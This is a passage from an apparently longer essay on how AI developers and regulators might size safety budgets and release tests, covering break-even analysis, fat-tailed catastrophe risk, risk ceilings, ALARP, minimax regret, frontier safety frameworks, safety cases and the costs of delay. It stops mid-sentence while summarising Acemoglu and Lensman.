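A developer could still roughly estimate the harm from fraud. Suppose a release leads to a billion additional scam messages a year, 1 in 20,000 of them succeeds, and the average victim loses $1,000. The harm is then $50 million a year. But if each of the three inputs could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about $2 million to $1.35 billion. The top of that range is 729 times the bottom, and learning any one input exactly would reduce that ratio to 81.

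### Whether a partial figure is better than none

One side in the dispute over such figures argues that anything left out counts as zero. The EPA made this point about its own carbon values in 2023, warning that they were probably too low because it could not model every kind of climate damage. The Cost of Carbon Project agrees but still recommends the values as the best available. A developer's safety budget would list a month's lost sales as a sum of money but might describe damage to public trust only in words.

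Opponents argue that invented or very uncertain prices are worse than none. Clark writes that such prices mislead the public and encourage officials to weigh doubtful sums against costs they know much better. When the EPA stopped pricing the health benefits of cleaner air, it likewise said its past practice had given the public "a false sense of precision", according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026). The agency plans to resume pricing those benefits once its updated models are good enough.

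The first rule affected was for new power plant turbines. In its 2024 proposal, the EPA estimated that cutting fine particles and ozone would bring long-term health benefits of up to $670 million, but it made no such estimate for the final rule, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. Milford (2026) objects in *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* that the agency appears to be abandoning decades of its own work on calculating benefits reliably.

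Susan Dudley, who directs a centre for regulatory studies at George Washington University, takes a position between the two in The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles*. She thinks the EPA did exaggerate the benefits of cleaner air. It combined several worst-case assumptions, applied a national average to every ton of pollution regardless of who lived nearby, and assumed that benefits continued at pollution levels lower than any researchers had studied. But she says leaving the benefits out is not the solution. She recommends most-likely estimates, a reasonable range and more research on the biggest uncertainties.

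Her approach answers much of the objection about precision. Nobody who sees a range of $2 million to $1.35 billion will think the developer knows the cost of fraud. But someone could later copy the $50 million figure into another document without the range.

A partial figure can also be too high. Omissions make it too low only if analysts have left out more harm than benefit. That may well be true of carbon, but an AI model can also bring unpriced benefits, such as free tutoring or medical advice for people who could not otherwise get it. A developer that counts unpriced harms in its release test should try equally hard to count unpriced benefits.

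### Lower bounds and break-even analysis

Many decisions don't require a precise estimate of harm. Suppose a developer can document $150 million of fraud that its model would make possible, knowing that this leaves out smaller thefts, distress and time wasted on checking messages. The $150 million is a lower bound, since the true harm is at least that large. A $20 million filter that prevented a fifth of the fraud would save at least $30 million, so it would be worth buying however large the omitted harms are.

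If the filter costs $40 million instead, the lower bound no longer settles the matter. The developer can then use break-even analysis, which asks how large a harm must be to justify the spending:

break-even harm = cost of the measure ÷ share of the harm it prevents

The filter is worth buying if the total harm is at least $200 million, which is $40 million divided by a fifth. Documented fraud accounts for $150 million of that, so the undocumented harm needs to be at least $50 million, or 25 cents for each of 200 million people. The developer may not know whether the true figure is $1 or $20 per person, but it only has to decide whether the figure is at least 25 cents.

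The same method can test a whole budget. In the example release, the best budget for catastrophe alone is $230 million. Suppose the developer considers spending $300 million because the same work would also reduce diffuse harms at the same rate. The extra $70 million removes about $50 million of expected harm from catastrophe, so it must also remove about $20 million of diffuse harm to pay for itself. By this stage, the extra spending removes only about 5% of the initial diffuse harm, so that initial harm must be about $390 million, or roughly $2 each for 200 million people.

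However, that is the break-even point for the extra $70 million as a whole. The last dollar is worth spending only if the diffuse harm started at about $1 billion or more, or $5 each. If the true figure is $2 each, the developer would do better to stop at about $263 million, because each dollar beyond that would prevent less than a dollar of harm. The net benefit of the earlier spending offsets that loss when the increase is judged as a whole.

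If a lower bound on the harm plus the costs still to be paid exceeds the benefits, the release fails the release test. If the total is below the benefits, the developer still can't conclude that the release passes, because the harm left out of the bound might be large enough to push the total above them. To approve a release, the developer needs an upper bound on the harm, which is much harder to find when some of the harms have never been measured.

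Break-even analysis is most useful for harms that people refuse to price, though it then depends heavily on an estimate of how effective the safeguards are. Suppose that in a country of 300 million people, $30 million of safeguards would make it harder for officials to use a model to rig elections. The harm is a lasting loss of citizens' control over their government. The table shows how large that harm would have to be to justify the safeguards.

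| Reduction in the chance of losing control | Break-even harm | Per citizen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $30 billion | $100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $3 trillion | $10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | $300 trillion | $1 million |

Few people would value the harm of permanently losing the power to remove their government at less than $100, so the safeguards in the first row are easy to justify. Those in the last row are justified only if every citizen would value the harm at $1 million or more, and people could reasonably disagree about that. The developer has to judge whether its safeguards are closer to the first row or the last, but it can do that without putting an exact price on self-government.

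## Criteria for when the expected harm cannot be calculated

The calculations so far assume that a developer can estimate the average harm from a catastrophe. For the worst catastrophes, that average may not exist, or it may depend mostly on where the analyst stops counting. The developer can then use other criteria, such as a maximum permitted risk, but each requires somebody to choose another number in place of the average.

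### How the largest harms can dominate the average

In the example release, a catastrophe does exactly $1 trillion of harm. Suppose instead that it does at least $100 billion, and that harm a hundred times as large is only ten times rarer. This distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme losses are likely enough to dominate the average. The average is infinite unless the analyst sets a limit on the largest possible harm. The table uses three such limits, with each life valued at $10 million. The starting risk is still 1 in 1,000, and k is still $100 million.

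| Largest harm counted | Average harm | Best budget, original curve | Best budget, slower curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity dies | $58 trillion | $635m | $2.3bn |
| Everyone alive dies | $182 trillion | $751m | $4.2bn |
| Everyone dies, and future people multiply the loss by 1,000 | $5,800 trillion | $1.1bn | $24bn |

The model and its safeguards are the same in every row. On the slower curve, changing the assumed largest harm changes the budget tenfold.

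The choice would matter much less if the tail were thinner. If harm a hundred times as large were a hundred times rarer, moving from the first row to the second would raise the average from $1.2 trillion to only $1.5 trillion. The developer therefore needs to know how quickly larger harms become rarer, but it has no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate this.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that fat tails are almost unavoidable when people learn about a danger from limited experience. He measures the danger by how much consumption people would give up today to guarantee one more unit in the future. They would give up more if they might be very poor by then.

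Let C be future consumption, where today's is 1, and let η measure how strongly people dislike risk. An extra unit of future consumption is then worth C^(−η). If η is 2, it is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. With Y as the logarithm of C, the amount people would give up today is

β·E[exp(−ηY)]

where E is the average over all possible futures and β discounts the future.

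If Y follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a known mean μ and a known spread s, this average is

β·exp(−ημ + η²s²/2)

which is finite. Weitzman notes that thousands of articles and books rely on formulas of this kind. But nobody knows the true spread. People have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, and they should allow for every value of s that those observations leave open.

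Averaging over the possible spreads turns the normal distribution into Student's t-distribution. The two are similar in the middle but differ greatly in the tails. With ten degrees of freedom, which represent roughly ten observations' worth of knowledge, the chance of an outcome at least five estimated spreads below the mean is about 1 in 3,700, compared with about 1 in 3.5 million under the normal distribution.

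Very bad outcomes then dominate the average. Each time Y falls by 1, consumption falls by 63%, and with η at 2, an extra unit of consumption becomes 7.4 times as valuable. Far out in the tail, the probability falls much more slowly. If the estimated spread is 1, an outcome 101 below the mean is only about 10% less likely than one 100 below it. The probability multiplied by the value therefore keeps growing as outcomes get worse, which makes the average infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes the average finite.

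Weitzman's dismal theorem extends this result to many other distributions with an unknown spread. Because extreme events are rare, people learn a lot from experience about ordinary outcomes but very little about the extreme ones, which affect the average most. In this version, any steady aversion to risk is enough, because the fat tail is in the logarithm of consumption.

His own example is global warming. He uses 22 published studies and an estimate of the extra warming from gases released by thawing soils to put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at 5% and above 20°C at 1%. He calls these numbers extremely crude, but thinks people who can't rule out such outcomes have no good reason to treat their probability as zero.

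### Putting a limit on the value of survival

Weitzman does not believe that people would really give up everything to avoid a tiny risk. To get a finite answer, he assumes a level of consumption, D, below which people die. He derives it from λ, a counterpart of the value of a statistical life, which measures what survival is worth as a multiple of current consumption:

D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η − 1))

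If η is 2 and λ is 100, D is about 1% of today's consumption. Weitzman considers a λ of 100 roughly right for an individual life but probably much too low for civilisation or all life on Earth. If λ is 1,000, D is about 0.1%.

When η is 2, the share of consumption that people would give up to remove a probability q of a life-ending catastrophe is qλ/(1 + qλ). Weitzman works out one case, in which q is 1 in 200, λ is 1,000 and people would give up 83% of their consumption. The same formula gives the other figures in the table.

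| Chance of the catastrophe | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 33% | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% |

The answer is no longer infinite, but it now depends on λ, which Weitzman admits nobody knows how to measure for a civilisation. Other ways of removing the infinity, such as ignoring all outcomes below a chosen probability, also give a large number that depends on an arbitrary cutoff. He prefers a limit based on the value of life because economists have at least some evidence about that value.

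### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of distribution matters but replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed this reply in a 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, using building codes as an example. A regulator who plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years might ban building within 100 metres of a fault. Planning for rarer and stronger earthquakes would usually change the distance a little, then not at all. If the theorem applied, the right distance would keep growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and there would be no best rule.

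To find out when this happens, Nordhaus puts the fat tail in consumption itself instead of its logarithm. Suppose outcomes become eight times rarer with each halving of consumption. If risk aversion, η, is 2, each halving roughly doubles the loss in wellbeing, so the rarer outcomes add less and less to the average. If η is 5, each halving multiplies the loss by 16, so the loss grows faster than the outcomes become rarer, and the average is infinite. In general, for the average to be infinite, η has to exceed one plus the Pareto parameter, which measures how quickly larger losses become rarer and is 3 in this example.

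To estimate that parameter, Nordhaus collected data on falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of the cases, usually because of war or turmoil in commodity prices. His estimates of the parameter ranged from about 2.3 for the worst disasters to about 4.5. If the parameter is 3, the theorem would apply only if risk aversion were at least 4. Nordhaus considers that higher than people normally show, and Weitzman thinks 2 is plausible.

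This is useful evidence about disasters that countries survived. A country in a civil war can still trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them, but a worldwide AI catastrophe might leave no one able to help.

Nordhaus also rejects the assumption that the loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under that assumption, the world would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small its chance of hitting, even 1 in 10^20. Weitzman's minimum level of consumption avoids this absurd result, so the two largely agree that the loss should have a limit, but they disagree about how much confidence anyone can have in an answer that depends on that limit.

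Part of the dispute is about the climate evidence. Nordhaus objects that Weitzman averaged the pessimistic ends of 22 studies, which lets studies with little data exaggerate the danger, and says he should have combined the studies first. Averaging the most pessimistic figures in an AI survey can lead to the same mistake. Nordhaus also uses ice cores covering 400,000 years to argue that doubling carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12°C. A physical limit like this would rule out the infinite average.

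Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technicalities. His original article lists runaway computer systems as another possible catastrophe but doesn't analyse them. It compares climate change with asteroid strikes and genetically modified crops, which he considers better understood. Astronomers know asteroids' orbits and how often large ones have hit the Earth. Countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature, so modified crops are unlikely to overwhelm wild plants. Advanced AI seems closer to his description of climate change, since there is no long record of similar systems and no known limit on the damage.

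Nordhaus's most useful point for a developer is that the theorem leaves out what policy can do. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, an infinite loss from them would not affect what anyone should do. Likewise, a safety budget should depend only on the part of the tail that safety work can change. But a developer can choose not to release, which avoids all the risk that a release would add, so the release test should depend on the whole tail.

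### Why several catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society facing many possible catastrophes shouldn't always prevent every one whose prevention is worth more than it costs.

In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a known future date, and each would halve consumption. With η at 2, society would give up 33% of its consumption, now and at that date, to prevent one of them if it were the only threat. If the other were also going to happen, society would give up 40% to prevent the first, because people would expect to be poorer and each remaining unit of consumption would be more valuable. It would give up 60% to prevent both, less than twice the 40%, because paying to prevent the first leaves less to pay for preventing the second.

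Now suppose that preventing either one costs 35%. Each passes the usual test, since 40% is more than 35%. But after society has prevented one, preventing the other is worth only 33% of the remaining consumption, so society should prevent only one. With three catastrophes, it can even be best to prevent the second and third but not the first, although the first would be the best choice if society could prevent only one.

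Martin and Pindyck also apply their method to seven possible catastrophes, using very rough figures. With η, which measures aversion to risk, at 2, society should prevent a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With η at 4, it should add the climate catastrophe and drop bioterrorism and storms. A climate catastrophe is unlikely in any given year but very damaging, so greater aversion to risk makes preventing it much more valuable. The method works only if no catastrophe has too fat a tail. This is the same as Nordhaus's condition, so the method cannot rank catastrophes to which the dismal theorem applies.

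The interaction matters only when prevention is expensive compared with the whole economy. Twenty releases a year with $230 million of safety work each would cost $4.6 billion, or about 0.015% of American GDP, so a developer can still judge each budget separately. A government could not judge measures separately if it were considering a halt to AI development or Jones's spending of several percent of GDP. It would also have to count any safeguard that prevents several catastrophes as a single project. For example, one filter might block help with both engineered viruses and cyberattacks.

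### A maximum permitted risk

A risk ceiling is a maximum permitted probability of a stated harm, which the developer must meet whatever the cost. If the ceiling for the example release is 1 in 50,000, the developer must reduce the starting risk of 1 in 1,000 by a factor of 50. On the original curve, this costs k·ln 50, or $391 million. This cost is the same whether the catastrophe would do $100 billion or $10 trillion of harm.

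The developer still needs to know the starting risk and the risk-reduction curve. With a starting risk of 1 in 100, meeting the ceiling costs $621 million. On the slower curve, meeting it costs $4.9 billion even with the original starting risk. If half the starting risk cannot be removed, no budget can meet the ceiling, and the developer is not allowed to release the model, however large its benefits.

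A developer is unlikely to be able to show from experience alone that it has met the ceiling, since by the earlier calculation that would take about 150,000 releases without a catastrophe. Setting a ceiling therefore avoids the dispute over how to value the harm, but not the dispute over how likely it is.

British safety regulators already use ceilings on the probability of industrial accidents. The Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposes that the risk of an accident killing at least 50 people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. At $10 million per life, the example's $1 trillion catastrophe is equivalent to 100,000 deaths, 2,000 times as many. Lowering the ceiling in proportion gives 1 in 10 million a year. If all the risk from the release fell within one year, meeting this lower ceiling would cost $921 million.

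A ceiling must also have a defined scope. If each of 20 releases a year carried a risk of 1 in 50,000, the most the ceiling allowed, the combined risk would be about 1 in 2,500 a year, or nearly 4% over a century. A ceiling on the risk from each month of operation can also cover training and internal use, which a ceiling on releases leaves out, but it has to be much lower to give the same protection. A model with a risk of 1 in 50,000 a month has a total risk of about 1 in 2,100 over two years. Keeping that total at 1 in 50,000 would require a monthly ceiling of 1 in 1.2 million.

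### Spending until the cost is grossly disproportionate

British law also requires employers to reduce risks below such limits as far as is "reasonably practicable". Regulators call the resulting level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In the leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner had died when the side of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith held that an employer should weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it. The employer may refuse a precaution only by showing that this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

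Hand had made the same comparison in the barge case two years earlier, but the British test requires an employer to take a precaution that costs slightly more than it saves, and his formula does not.

The courts have never set a number for the disproportion. For nuclear sites, British regulators have started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With a factor of 3, the developer in the example should keep spending until another dollar removes only a third of a dollar of expected harm. The budget is then $340 million, and the remaining risk is 1 in 30,000. With a factor of 2 the budget is $300 million, and with a factor of 10 it is $461 million.

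If the $1 trillion estimate is right, the factor of 3 wastes about $43 million compared with the marginal rule. But the test gives the same budget as tripling the harm estimate under that rule, so the money is well spent if the developer has underestimated the harm threefold. The factor is a safety margin around an estimate, so a developer with no estimate of the harm can't apply it. Like the Hand formula, the test also doesn't determine whether the developer should release the model at all.

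### Minimising the largest regret

Sometimes a developer can give a range for the harm but no probabilities within it. Suppose the catastrophe would do either $100 billion or $10 trillion of harm. The developer can use minimax regret, a method the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. For each possible safety budget, the developer calculates the regret in both cases, which is how much more society pays in total than it would have paid if the developer had known the true harm. The developer then chooses the budget whose larger regret is smallest.

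| Safety spending | Regret if the harm is $100 billion | Regret if the harm is $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $9,439m |
| $230m | $140m | $670m |
| $307m | $211m | $211m |
| $392m | $294m | $30m |
| $461m | $362m | $0 |

Under minimax regret, the best choice is to spend $307 million, where the two regrets are equal. A developer that gave the two cases even odds would apply the marginal rule to the average harm of about $5 trillion and spend $392 million, so minimax regret is less cautious here than averaging. The marginal rule would also give $307 million if the higher harm had a 21% chance, so a developer that thinks it more likely than that should spend more.

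The method also depends on which cases the developer includes. If the worst case is $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the budget rises from $307 million to $497 million. Adding a case in which the catastrophe does no harm lowers the $307 million budget only to $288 million. Fat tails cause the same difficulty as before, because somebody has to decide how bad the worst case can be. If the worst case were infinite, the developer's regret would be infinite at any budget.

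### Precaution against catastrophic harm

The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a common form of the precautionary principle, under which governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because doing nothing also has dangers. Suppose a developer has finished its $230 million of safety work, and releasing the model still carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The model would also help hospitals defend themselves, and without it there is a 1 in 5,000 chance of an equally damaging attack. A rule against any option with a risk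 above 1 in 50,000 forbids both releasing the model and holding it back. Comparing expected harms favours release, because the expected harm is $100 million if the developer releases the model and $200 million if it doesn't.

Sunstein nonetheless defends a narrower principle in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007). He thinks special precautions make sense against catastrophic harms, partly because people often underestimate the expected loss and politicians tend to delay measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Where nobody can assign probabilities, he sees a case for concentrating on the worst outcomes, as long as the precautions don't cost too much or create similar dangers.

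Taken to its limit, this becomes the maximin rule, under which the developer chooses the option with the least bad worst case. If the worst case is $10 trillion of harm, the rule sets a budget of $461 million and gives no weight to the possibility of smaller harm. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, considers maximin reasonable only when people lack reliable probabilities, find the worst outcome unacceptable, and care little about gains beyond the guaranteed minimum. Many AI releases would fail the last condition, since supporters expect large benefits in medicine and science. The rule is easier to defend for a release that would bring little beyond a company's lead over its rivals.

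Weitzman raises the same worry about his theorem, which he calls a generalised precautionary principle. He asks whether taking it too literally would freeze all progress, and says he doesn't know the full answer. He recommends judging case by case how much people know about the limits of the damage.

### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers use a simpler criterion in their own safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes these frameworks as protocols to keep risks "at an acceptable level". Developers usually name a dangerous capability and promise certain safeguards if a model reaches it. For example, a developer might promise to protect a model's weights more strictly once the model can give serious help with a biological weapon.

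Such a threshold is easier to apply than a risk ceiling, because testing a model's capabilities is easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But it makes the safety budget jump at the threshold. If the model in the example falls just short of the threshold and the developer therefore does no safety work, society bears $1 billion of expected harm. A $230 million budget would have reduced the total cost to $330 million.

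In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They think a framework should state the maximum risk the company will accept, as a probability and a severity. It should also specify which test results would require which level of protection, and explain why that protection keeps the risk below the maximum. If the company can't provide that protection, it should pause.

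No company scored 25% or more on defining the risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Several companies also judged their risk relative to that of their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A framework that combined the best commitment any company had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so stricter commitments are evidently possible. The scores measure what companies have written down, not how safely they act or how well their safeguards work.

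Acting on a threshold can disrupt much of a developer's work. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra models might have a critical level of cyber capability, the highest threshold in its own framework. Without waiting for proof, it required its strictest security for all work on those models, and much of that work stopped until staff could move it to more secure systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run to gather more evidence about its models' behaviour.

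eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI called its framework outdated and was rewriting it at the time. A company that writes its own thresholds can raise them as easily as lower them, and Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. In California, a large developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, less than 1% of the $230 million budget.

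In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs proposed making such rules compulsory through national safety regulation based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Such a law would stop companies from opting out, but legislators would still have to decide how much risk may remain once a model has crossed a threshold and its developer has added the required safeguards.

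### Safety cases and the chance that the argument is wrong

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. If one is required before release, the developer has to justify the release, rather than others having to prove that the model is dangerous. Stelling and colleagues describe the usual arguments in safety cases for AI: that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

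The word "acceptably" means that a safety case needs a risk ceiling or a similar standard. The developer must also allow for the chance that its argument is wrong. Suppose the developer concludes in a safety case for the example release that $391 million of work has reduced the risk to 1 in 50,000. If there is a 1% chance that this is wrong and the risk is still 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about 1 in 34,000, which is over the ceiling.

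The developer could allow for this by reducing the risk stated in its safety argument to about 1 in 99,000, which would raise its spending to about $460 million. If the chance of a failed argument is 2% or more, no amount of the same work can bring the overall risk below the ceiling. The developer would do better to pay for independent checks of the argument than for more of the safeguards it describes.

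### The price implied by a ceiling

A ceiling still implies a price for a catastrophe, although its supporters can say that it spares everyone from setting one. Any budget implies such a price, because there is some level of harm at which the marginal rule would have given the same spending. On the original curve, this harm is k divided by the remaining risk.

| Criterion | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Implied harm |
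|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal rule with $1 trillion of harm | $230m | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion |
| Minimax regret | $307m | 1 in 21,500 | $2.1 trillion |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 3 | $340m | 1 in 30,000 | $3 trillion |
| Ceiling of 1 in 50,000 | $391m | 1 in 50,000 | $5 trillion |
| Maximin with $10 trillion of harm | $461m | 1 in 100,000 | $10 trillion |
| Ceiling of 1 in 10 million | $921m | 1 in 10 million | $1,000 trillion |

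For a catastrophe that kills 100,000 people, a ceiling of 1 in 50,000 implies a value of $50 million per life, five times the figure in the example. The ceiling derived from the British rule implies $10 billion per life. A regulator might defend either number, but it should know what value per life its ceiling implies.

The implied price also depends on how expensive safety work is. If k were $10 million, meeting the ceiling of 1 in 50,000 would cost $39 million and imply only $500 billion of harm. The developer could stop too early, because under the marginal rule $1 trillion of harm would justify spending $46 million. If k were $1 billion, meeting the same ceiling would cost $3.9 billion and imply $50 trillion of harm. A single ceiling for every developer therefore implies a lower price for the same lives when a developer's safeguards are cheaper.

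Some advocates of ceilings would reject this translation into prices, perhaps because they think nobody has the right to expose millions of people to more than a certain risk without their consent, however large the benefits to others. On this view, the ceiling defines a right, and the implied price is a side effect of enforcing it. An economist can still point out that advocates need a reason to set the limit at 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 500,000, and that the cost of meeting each limit is likely to influence the choice.

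Stelling and colleagues give a more practical reason to state a ceiling. A company without one still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily tell what that level is or notice when it rises. The British system combines a published ceiling with the gross disproportion test, so a company must meet the ceiling at any cost and then keep spending while further safety is reasonably cheap. With k at $10 million, a developer under both rules would spend $57 million instead of stopping at $39 million.

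## Counting delay, lost services and what is learned by waiting

The budgets so far cover the money a developer spends on safety work. The work also takes time, and until it ends, nobody benefits from the model.

Suppose that in the example release, each $100 million of safety work causes enough delay to lose $50 million of public benefits. Each dollar of work then costs society $1.50, so the developer should stop when another dollar removes $1.50 of expected harm instead of $1. On the original curve, this lowers the best budget from about $230 million to k·ln(p₀H/1.5k), or about $190 million. The benefits needed to justify release change more, rising from $330 million to $435 million, which covers $190 million of spending, $95 million of lost benefits and $150 million of remaining expected harm. If each $100 million of work lost $400 million of benefits, the best budget would be only $69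 million.

A developer that starts safety work early can justify more of it, because work done while the model is still training need not delay the release. For example, two safeguards might each cost $20 million to build and remove $60 million of expected harm. If engineers can build the first during training, it is worth buying. If the second delays the release by two weeks, and each week of delay loses $25 million of benefits, its total cost is $70 million, which is more than the harm it removes.

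The cost of a delay also depends on whether later models are delayed too. Suppose a model brings $1.2 billion of benefits over the year before its successor replaces it. If the successor arrives on schedule, a month's delay loses a twelfth of the benefits, or $100 million. If the successor is also a month late, the model still gets its full year, and the loss is a month's interest on $1.2 billion, about $5 million at 5% a year. But every later model then arrives a month late too, and the total cost of the delay includes those losses.

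Lost sales are a poor measure of what the public loses when a release is delayed. If customers spend a month's delay using a rival's model that is nearly as good, the developer loses a month's revenue, but the public loses only the difference in quality. If no rival sells anything similar, the public may lose more than the revenue, because many customers value a service at more than its price.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

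Delay would sacrifice the most if AI were about to make everyone much richer. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how large a one-time risk of extinction society should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year, five times the usual American rate. This applies the release test to a whole technology. In a later summary, Jones puts the acceptable risk at about a third under one common assumption about how people value consumption, and at 2% or less if they are more averse to risk. If AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk is about 25% even for people who are very averse to risk.

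The answers differ because they rest on different assumptions about how much extra money benefits people who are already rich. With log utility, where risk aversion γ (the earlier η) is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, so growth can raise wellbeing without limit. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling. On the scale used in the working-paper version of *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), an average American's wellbeing is now 6 and the ceiling is 7. Even infinite wealth would add only a sixth, and ordinary growth would eventually bring part of that anyway.

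The working paper gives these figures for the largest acceptable risk:

| Risk aversion, γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Only the last row fits the summary of "2% or less". With γ at 2, the working paper's figure is more than twice that.

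Longer life is worth so much more than money here because it isn't subject to the ceiling on the value more money can add. Someone with plenty of possessions still gains from more years to enjoy them. Halving a death rate of 1% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones also discounts the future by 1% a year, so the chance of death and the discount together make each year worth 2% less than the one before. With the lower death rate, the drop is 1.5%. A steady stream of good years is then worth a third more, and someone who cares about nothing else would accept up to a 25% chance of losing everything to get it.

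A simpler model in the same paper shows how fragile the log-utility answer is. Society runs the AI for some number of years. Each year raises consumption, c, at a rate g and carries a risk of extinction, δ. Society should stop when

v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for an average American today, from $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 of consumption. If growth is 10% and the risk is 1% a year, society should run the AI until v reaches 10. With log utility that takes 40 years, in which people become 55 times richer and face a 33% risk of extinction. With γ at 2 it takes 4.5 years, for a gain of 57% and a risk of 4%. But if the risk is 2% a year, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6. Society should then never switch the AI on, even with log utility. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the point.

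The same condition implies that rich and poor people will accept different levels of risk. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption. That person would switch on the AI at a risk of 2% a year, but the average American would not.

Giving more weight to future people lowers the acceptable risk if AI doesn't extend life, but raises it if AI does. With infinite consumption and γ at 3, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9% if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 27% to 91% if they halve. The 91% depends partly on the population growing faster forever because fewer people die. If the same number of people were born each year but lived twice as long, someone who didn't discount the future at all would accept a risk of up to 50%.

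One release brings only a small part of any such growth or medical progress, so it can justify a developer taking only a small part of the 25% risk. Jones also acknowledges leaving out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer.

Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds a six-month pause to the simpler model. In this version, AI raises growth to 30% a year and carries an existential risk of 1% a year, which the pause lowers to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises the value of the future by as much as 3.3%, but only when risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. In the other cases, the lost growth outweighs the added safety. The pause helps the most risk-averse planner least, because that planner would run the AI for only a few years anyway and so gains little from a lower annual risk. Houlden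 also calculated the best length of pause, but according to an August 2025 correction, the code missed some cases in which pausing is best.

### What a delay can reveal

The pause Houlden considers makes AI safer by a known amount, but a delay is often more valuable for the information it provides about how dangerous the model is.

In the earlier case, where half the risk would remain whatever the safeguards, releasing the model after the safety work brought $700 million of benefits against $600 million of remaining expected harm, a net gain of $100 million. Suppose the irremovable risk is equally likely to be zero or 1 in 1,000, and one more test would show which. If it is zero, release brings a net gain of $600 million. If it is 1 in 1,000, release brings a net loss of $400 million, so the developer holds the model back. With the test, the average gain is $300 million instead of $100 million,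 so the developer should be willing to accept up to $200 million in combined costs from the test and the delay.

Economists call this gain option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A test that caught the dangerous model only half the time would be worth $100 million. If the benefits were $1.5 billion, the developer would release the model whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing unless it also showed which safeguards to buy.

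The test would also be worth less if the developer could release the model, find out whether it was dangerous and withdraw it before it did much harm. Economists who study how fast society should adopt AI disagree about whether that is possible.

### Learning with time or learning through use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some of the sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to return to the old one. The paper's example is schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

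In their illustration, society starts with a 20% belief that a disaster will happen at some point. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, so every quiet year is slightly reassuring. After t years without a disaster, the belief falls to

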